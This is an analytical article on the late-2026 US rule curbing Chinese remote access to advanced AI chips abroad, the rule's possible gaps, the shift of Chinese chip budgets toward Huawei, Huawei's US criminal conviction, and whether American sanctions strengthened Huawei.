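Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that leave a country. A customer that rents computing power receives none of these, only the results of the calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and legally rent them to a Chinese AI developer.

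The bureau had already made it harder for Chinese companies to own such chips abroad. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), it said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. But Chinese companies could still rent the chips from other owners.

They had good reason to, because Beijing was keeping most Nvidia chips out of the mainland while letting companies use them overseas. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reported an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips in foreign data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. To replace all of that, China would need to increase the computing power from its other sources by half.

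### What the rule requires

The bureau's "interim final rule" took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

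The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a score that takes account of both a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it uses:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

An H100 does 1,979 trillion FP8 operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and 758 H100s would reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B300 scores 54,000 in FP4, so about 220 of them, or three racks, would reach it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the total for "linked" data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

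That is too little to train the largest models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it based R1 on. It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so 758 H100s would have taken about five months. A model with 10 trillion parameters or more, the size for which Huawei is planning its largest clusters, would probably take years.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shops and social media show their users, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

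The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on illegally. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The separate limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them.

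### Where the rule could leak

A Chinese company may still be able to rent chips from several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. This would be of little use for training, but it could work for inference, which does not need all the chips to work together.

The exemption for recommender systems could be harder to police. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all run such systems on a huge scale, and the chips used to recommend videos on a social media app can also be used to train a language model. Officials would have to find out what a cluster was being used for as well as who was renting it.

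A Chinese developer could also rent through a company registered elsewhere. To prevent this, the bureau expects data centres and chip suppliers to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip purchases.

The threat against existing data centres is weaker. An operator that continues without a licence after the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which matters far more if it wants to buy more Nvidia chips than if it already has all it needs. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier services could be challenged, and suggests that companies comment on the 12 million limit and how the bureau adds up linked sites. The bureau could therefore still change the details that matter most to Chinese customers.

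### Why the rule came in November

The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and shortly before the announcement The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was nearly finished.

A scandal at Nvidia then put pressure on the Commerce Department to act. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after revelations about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect it of diverting other chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

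The Commerce Department issued the rule four days after Huang resigned. Unusually, the department announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since the department had already been preparing to restrict remote access.

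Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump pressed it to, according to Frank (2026), *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*. The rule remained in force, and in early December Chinese companies were still waiting to see how strictly the government would apply it.

### How much demand could move to Ascend

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He expected delays in training Tencent's next models, but predicted that Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on Chinese chips. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

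Smaller AI developers were already struggling. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Both examples come from an early December Reuters report that appears in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The report's unnamed sources said China's three biggest AI spenders were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, although none had decided how much.

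| Company | Reported plans for 2027 | Huawei's expected role |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Might move up to half its Nvidia budget; may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs | Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier, as in 2026 |
| Alibaba | Moving part of its overseas Nvidia budget; will spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit | None reported |
| ByteDance | Making a similar shift; will spend more on its own chips | Continuing supplier, alongside Cambricon |

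Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. If Huawei won half of that, or 15 billion yuan (about US$2.1 billion), the money would equal about a sixth of the US$12 billion Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026. At the price Huawei quoted in September, it would buy 60,000 cards with one Ascend 950DT each, using nearly a fifth of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

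Tencent would get much less computing power for its money from Huawei than from Nvidia. At Epoch AI's assumed price of US$40,000 per B300, US$2.1 billion would buy about 52,000 Nvidia chips, with nearly six times the total FP4 speed of the 60,000 Huawei chips. This comparison leaves out servers, networks and electricity, but it helps explain why Tencent was renting Nvidia chips abroad.

Huawei could not fill its existing Chinese orders, so new ones are more likely to raise prices and lengthen waiting times than to increase output in the short term. Some of the money may not reach any Chinese chipmaker. Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one said Tencent would spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026.

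Another part of the rule affects Huawei's Chinese rivals more than Huawei. Since January 2025, chip factories outside China have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they show otherwise. The new rule leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and was steering them towards much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

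Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so it has little more to lose from this change. Some of its competitors may now have to turn to SMIC, where Huawei reportedly has priority. They would have fewer chips to compete with Huawei's Ascend line, but they would also need some of the limited SMIC capacity that Huawei relies on.

Huawei would lose some of its new demand if the US government withdrew the rule or granted licences freely, because Chinese companies could go back to renting Nvidia chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November and said the rule broke agreements between Xi and Trump, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. The ministry also asked for talks, and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January.

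### The Brooklyn verdict

The criminal case began in 2018 and led to the indictment that the Commerce Department cited when it put Huawei on the Entity List. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and Ren's daughter, at the United States' request. American prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about Skycom, a Huawei subsidiary that did business in Iran. Skycom's ownership mattered to the bank because handling dollar payments for business in Iran could violate American sanctions.

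Meng fought extradition for nearly three years. In September 2021 she reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and drop it if the defendant meets certain terms. She returned to China, and a court later dismissed the charges against her, but the case against Huawei continued.

Prosecutors also accused Huawei of stealing technology from American companies. They alleged that it had sold routers containing code copied from Cisco, and that an employee had taken part of a phone-testing robot from a T-Mobile laboratory so that others could photograph and measure it. These allegations concern network equipment and phones, so they provide little evidence about how Huawei developed its Ascend chips.

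The trial lasted more than two months, with over 60 prosecution witnesses and 15 for the defence (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). On 24 November the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that Huawei had operated as a criminal enterprise. Three subsidiaries were also defendants: the phone company Huawei Device, its American arm, and Futurewei, another American subsidiary.

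Tysen Duva, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in the department's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) that Huawei had built its global business "on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception". His claim goes further than the verdict, because the jury rejected the charge that came closest to describing the whole company as criminal.

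Huawei also read too much into the acquittals. Its lawyer, Brian Heberlig, said the racketeering acquittal reflected a "good-faith compliance culture", and the company argued that the remaining charges were "equally without legal or factual merit". But the same jurors convicted Huawei on ten of those charges. Heberlig said he fully expected the company to appeal. The court has scheduled sentencing for September 2027.

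### What the conviction could cost Huawei

Frank reports that Huawei could face billions of dollars in penalties. The company made a net profit of about US$9.7 billion in 2025, so a US$2 billion fine would equal roughly a fifth of that. Huawei could afford it, although less comfortably after its weak first half of 2026.

The conviction probably makes US officials less likely to take Huawei off the Entity List. It could also make foreign banks and customers more cautious about dealing with the company, just as Huawei starts to offer AI chips abroad. The conviction does not itself add to the export controls, and Huawei already sells little in the United States.

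Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thinks the verdict is unlikely to slow Huawei. He told Ganglani that the company had grown despite years of sanctions and little access to the American market. He also expects the ruling to "strengthen Beijing's resolve to support Huawei", because earlier sanctions had led the government to back the company more strongly as a national champion.

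Huawei's recovery since 2021 supports the first part of that judgement. The second part is a prediction about Chinese leaders, and by early December no announced subsidy, order or policy had confirmed it. Beijing has taken Huawei's legal troubles seriously before. Days after Meng's arrest in 2018, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and it released them within hours of her release. But Beijing had strong reasons to support Huawei's chip business before the verdict, so it would be hard to tell whether any new support was a response to the conviction or to the shortage of AI chips.

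## Whether American sanctions strengthened Huawei

So far, American sanctions have helped China's chip industry more than they have helped Huawei. They gave Chinese chip suppliers a large customer and helped push Nvidia out of Huawei's home market, but they probably left Huawei with less revenue and weaker AI chips than it would have had with continued access to TSMC.

Ren's thanks imply that the sanctions made Huawei stronger than it would otherwise have been. The usual reasons given are that the sanctions made the company invest more, gave its Chinese suppliers a customer and gave Huawei a market without Nvidia. Even if all of these are true, Huawei could still have lost overall, because it also lost access to the world's leading chip manufacturer.

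### The argument that the sanctions backfired

Xu Zhijun, also known as Eric Xu, argued in mid-2026 that American sanctions had strengthened Huawei. Asked how the company had come up with LogicFolding, its method of stacking one layer of circuits on another, he replied that "we wouldn't have done something like this" if the United States had not forced China's companies into it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*.

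Jensen Huang agrees, although he runs Nvidia, Huawei's main competitor. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that the controls had failed because they gave Chinese companies both the motivation and the government support to develop faster. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from René Haas, chief executive of the British chip designer Arm, that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up". Both men have a commercial interest in selling to China. Before the controls, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire.

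Balbontin (2025) makes a fuller case in *Backfire*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He argues that Huawei is more innovative than it was before the controls, and that the United States tried to "kill" the company and failed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls since the Cold War, collects early verdicts that the sanctions had left Huawei "crippled", "kneecapped" or "decimated". Huawei's recovery disproves those verdicts, but the company could still be worse off than it would have been without the sanctions.

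The early history of Ascend is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) says that TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and that Huawei then moved production to mainland China and was making a slightly better chip, the 910B, by 2022. But TechInsights took a 910B apart in October 2024 and found a processor made by TSMC, so some of the progress that ITIF credits to Chinese factories came from Taiwan.

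### Choosing the right comparison

Comparing Huawei today with Huawei before the sanctions means attributing every change since 2019 to them, including the effects of the worldwide AI boom that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. McGuire notes that by late 2025 Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand alone. Huawei had been selling an AI chip since 2019, so the boom would probably have brought it many more buyers even without sanctions.

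It is better to compare Huawei with what it would have been in 2026 if the United States had imposed no controls. It would still be buying processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and its phones would still have Google's apps, but it would be competing with Nvidia for every large order in China.

Judging whether sanctions strengthened Huawei requires imagining what would have happened without both the measures against Huawei and the rules of October 2022. Those rules restricted advanced AI chips for all of China, so TSMC would have needed an American licence to make Huawei's best ones even without the measures against Huawei. If Huawei has access to TSMC in this alternative, then to be fair Nvidia should also be able to sell in China. Nobody can observe this alternative, but Huawei's accounts, its chips and the experience of other Chinese companies give some idea of it.

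### Whether Huawei invested more

Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after 2019 than before, but it took up a much larger share of revenue. Without sanctions, Huawei might have spent a smaller share of a larger revenue. In 2018 it spent 14.1% of its revenue on research. At that rate, it would have needed revenue of 1,364 billion yuan in 2025 to pay for the 192.3 billion it actually spent. Its revenue had grown 26% a year over the four years to 2018, and would have had to grow about 9.5% a year after that to reach this level. Huawei might well have managed 9.5% without sanctions, so it is unclear whether they raised its total research spending.

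The sanctions had a clearer effect on what Huawei spent its money on. In October 2024 Ren said the sanctions had forced the company to develop its own tools, Lim reported. He also called American tools "very good" and noted that competitors not under sanctions could still use them. Huawei's own tools protect it against another ban, but much of the money went on replacing things its competitors could buy.

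Xu's example, LogicFolding, does more than replace a foreign technology. The sanctions gave Huawei a strong reason to develop it early, because SMIC can't shrink transistors as far as TSMC can. But Nvidia also plans to stack processors, starting in 2028, even though it has access to TSMC's best processes. Without sanctions, Huawei might have turned to stacking a few years later, with better transistors.

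### What happened to other Chinese companies

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of American controls by comparing Chinese companies that faced them with similar ones that did not. If the two groups were developing in parallel before the controls took effect, any difference that appears afterwards is probably due to the controls.

Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 rule that restricted exports of certain civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, and officials removed 18 before it took effect. The economists compared companies that had imported goods on the final list with companies that had imported only the removed goods.

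Two other studies examined companies on the Entity List, which includes Huawei. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, matched listed companies with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared the accounts of 149 listed companies with those of unlisted ones.

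| Study | American measure | Estimated effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Rule of 2007 on goods with military uses | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41%, sales down 3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, companies added from 2013 to 2019 | Patent applications down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, accounts from 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%, total assets down 36%, employment down 33% |

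The 2007 rule provides the best evidence that controls can encourage research. The increase came mainly from private companies, which makes it more relevant to Huawei than an increase from state-owned ones would be. The companies also filed more patent applications that the Chinese authorities later granted, so they were not just filing more worthless ones. But when Liu and colleagues paired each affected company with a very similar one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant while the increase in research spending did not.

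Those companies also faced a much milder shock than Huawei. They lost access to certain imported goods, while Huawei lost access to most American technology and then to its chip manufacturer. Some of them began doing research only after the rule, whereas Huawei was already spending more than 100 billion yuan a year on research when the sanctions began.

In the World Bank study, the whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The companies with the most valuable patents in their industries suffered less. Huawei had research operations in the United States and was also one of China's leading inventors, so the first finding suggests it was hurt more than other companies and the second suggests it was hurt less. The study excludes patent applications filed after 2019, so it cannot show whether the companies later made up for the loss of American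 partners.

Albertson and colleagues found that listed companies' revenue fell further over the five years after listing, especially in electronics and computing. But listing had no significant effect on their solvency, which suggests that they shrank without going bankrupt. The study may miss some failures because it covers only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing. The average listed company in the study had about 640 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan. Huawei's 2019 revenue was more than 1,200 times as large, which helps explain how it could afford to replace so many suppliers when smaller companies could not.

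The same paper cites several recent studies that found more patents or higher research intensity at companies on the Entity List, contrary to the World Bank's result. Research intensity is research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls, as happened at Huawei in 2021.

Another study, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), examined patent applications in technologies that the United States restricted. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in these fields compared with unrestricted ones. The study also suggests that Chinese companies focused on the American market filed fewer patents abroad because they had less reason to innovate once that market shrank. Sanctions can therefore discourage research by closing off a market, even as they encourage a company to replace its imports.

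### A customer for Chinese suppliers

The strongest evidence for Ren's claim concerns Chinese suppliers. The US policy journal American Affairs places Huawei at the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies across the semiconductor supply chain, along with some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Ren said at his February 2025 meeting with Xi that he was leading a network of this size to make China more than 70% self-sufficient.

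Other companies under American controls have also turned to Chinese suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers stopped selling to the Chinese companies the controls targeted. Those companies soon found new suppliers in China, according to *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They also bought more from companies in countries allied with the United States. From 2020, American rules blocked Huawei from buying most chips from such companies, which left it more dependent than the others on Chinese suppliers.

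Liu and colleagues found that domestic suppliers of the goods restricted in 2007 more than quadrupled their patent applications in the same technologies. But the increase was only 0.07 applications per supplier a year, from an average of about 0.02. They also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. Some of these companies may have become suppliers because of the controls, which could exaggerate the effect.

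The World Bank study supports a smaller version of this result. Patent applications rose modestly in the fields that supply knowledge to sanctioned technologies, but fell in the fields that build on those technologies. The controls could therefore help a Chinese maker of chip machinery while hurting a company that needed advanced chips.

China was trying to build up its own chip suppliers long before Trump's sanctions. The government set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, the following year. But this support did not get the best Chinese chip designers to buy from Chinese factories, and in 2019 Huawei was still the second-largest customer of Taiwan's TSMC. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says American controls helped bring together companies and researchers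 who had been less committed to replacing American technology.

If Huawei had kept access to TSMC, it would have had little reason to pay for SMIC's slower production and lower yields. The sanctions therefore created business for Chinese suppliers that state funding alone had not. But separate controls on chipmaking machines limited what those suppliers could make, and Huawei had to bear much of the cost of their inexperience.

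### A home market without Nvidia

Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes Huawei as the main beneficiary of Nvidia's retreat from China, because Huawei could expand research and production with little foreign competition. With more customers, Huawei also has more engineers using CANN and reporting its faults, which helps it improve CANN, one of its main weaknesses.

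American controls began this retreat, but Beijing has since prolonged it by keeping out most of the H200s that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. That argument became less convincing once Beijing kept out most of the better chips too. The controls gave Chinese leaders good reason to distrust American suppliers, but Beijing's own restrictions are also part of why Huawei has so little foreign competition.

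Without the controls, Nvidia would have sold far more chips in China, but that might not have kept Chinese rivals from growing. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to electric cars. Tesla was free to manufacture in China, and it helped develop a supply chain that now also serves its Chinese competitors. Many of its early Chinese employees left to join them. CSIS does not claim that export controls would have prevented this, but the example shows that China can produce strong rivals to an American company even without sanctions.

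The controls also made Huawei's protected market smaller. McGuire calculated that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese cloud companies were, and blamed the difference mainly on China's shortage of chips. Without controls, Chinese companies would probably have built much more, and Huawei would have competed for a share of a larger market.

By 2026 Huawei could not make enough Ascend chips for its existing customers. Keeping Nvidia out therefore helped Huawei charge more and choose its customers, but did little to increase the number of chips it sold. Protection from Nvidia will help Huawei more if its output catches up with Chinese demand.

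### Huawei with and without TSMC

Huawei's AI chips were much closer to Nvidia's in performance when TSMC made both. Huawei rated its 2019 Ascend 910 at 256 trillion FP16 operations a second, while Nvidia's 2020 A100 could do 312 trillion, about 1.2 times as many. Both chips used TSMC's 7-nanometre technology. By late 2025, according to McGuire, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best.

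Sanctions explain only part of that difference. Nvidia might have pulled ahead of Huawei anyway, as it did with AMD, another American designer that uses TSMC. But sanctions are the reason Huawei still uses 7-nanometre technology, which Nvidia last used for the A100. With TSMC, Huawei could have made chips of the same size with twice as many transistors, an advantage that Epoch AI expects to last until 2030. It could also have bought Korean memory openly and avoided the shortage that limits its output in 2026.

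Huawei's move from TSMC's processors to SMIC's gives a more direct comparison. The Ascend 950 scores lower than the older 910C on the measure of processing performance that American export rules use. McGuire thinks this may mean that SMIC is struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei chose smaller processors because SMIC's yields on large ones were too low, which would also mean that losing TSMC set Huawei back.

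The effect on the whole company was larger still. Huawei's revenue was below its 2020 level in every year from 2021 to 2025, by a total of 731 billion yuan, or more than US$100 billion. This includes revenue lost through the sale of Honor, which Huawei sold because of the sanctions. The weak phone market in 2022 would have reduced revenue anyway, but Huawei had been growing quickly until 2020, so assuming no further growth probably understates the revenue it lost to the sanctions.

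Even if Huawei owed all its AI chip revenue to the sanctions, the total for 2025 and 2026, including the US$12 billion it expected for 2026, would make up for less than a fifth of that shortfall in phone sales. AI chips may eventually bring in much more.

Huawei has gained some independence in return. Another American ban would do it far less damage than the one in 2020, and Chinese customers can rely on Huawei when Washington changes its rules. But this independence is valuable mainly because the United States imposes such bans.

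### Why the two sides still disagree

Critics and defenders of the controls agree on many of these facts. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term and that they have made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent. The two sides disagree mainly about which effect matters more and what the controls are supposed to achieve.

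Balbontin treats the sanctions as an attempt to destroy Huawei, so he regards its survival as their failure. McGuire says the 2022 controls were meant to keep China from developing and running AI models on a large scale. By his standard they are working, because Huawei makes too few chips, and those chips are too weak. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the official purpose of those controls was also to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for uses contrary to American security and foreign policy interests. When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it cited the company's alleged business with Iran.

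Some critics care more about the controls' effect on American companies than on Huawei. ITIF argues that these companies need large foreign markets to pay for their next generation of products. The New York Fed study estimated that the controls cost the average affected American supplier US$857 million in market value, or US$130 billion in total. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, written in defence of the controls, accepts that they reduce companies' sales but argues that a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters more. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of damage to innovation at 30 American and allied chip companies. Nvidia has also grown very quickly with few sales in China, although an AI boom can hide lost sales that would hurt a company in an ordinary market.

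The two sides also have different periods in mind. According to McGuire, the computing power needed to train the most advanced models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, it would grow about 74-fold in three years, so even a short delay in obtaining chips could leave Chinese developers far behind. People who expect AI to transform economies or armed forces within a few years will value that delay highly.

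Critics worry more about the 2030s. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive memory and lithography machines, the United States will lose customers and find it harder to restrict China again. Liu and colleagues warn of this danger but do not conclude that export controls are a mistake. They say it is still unclear whether the extra research leads to lasting gains in technology. China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2019, so the long-term harm to the United States depends on how much the controls sped up that effort. Nobody has yet measured this for advanced AI chips.
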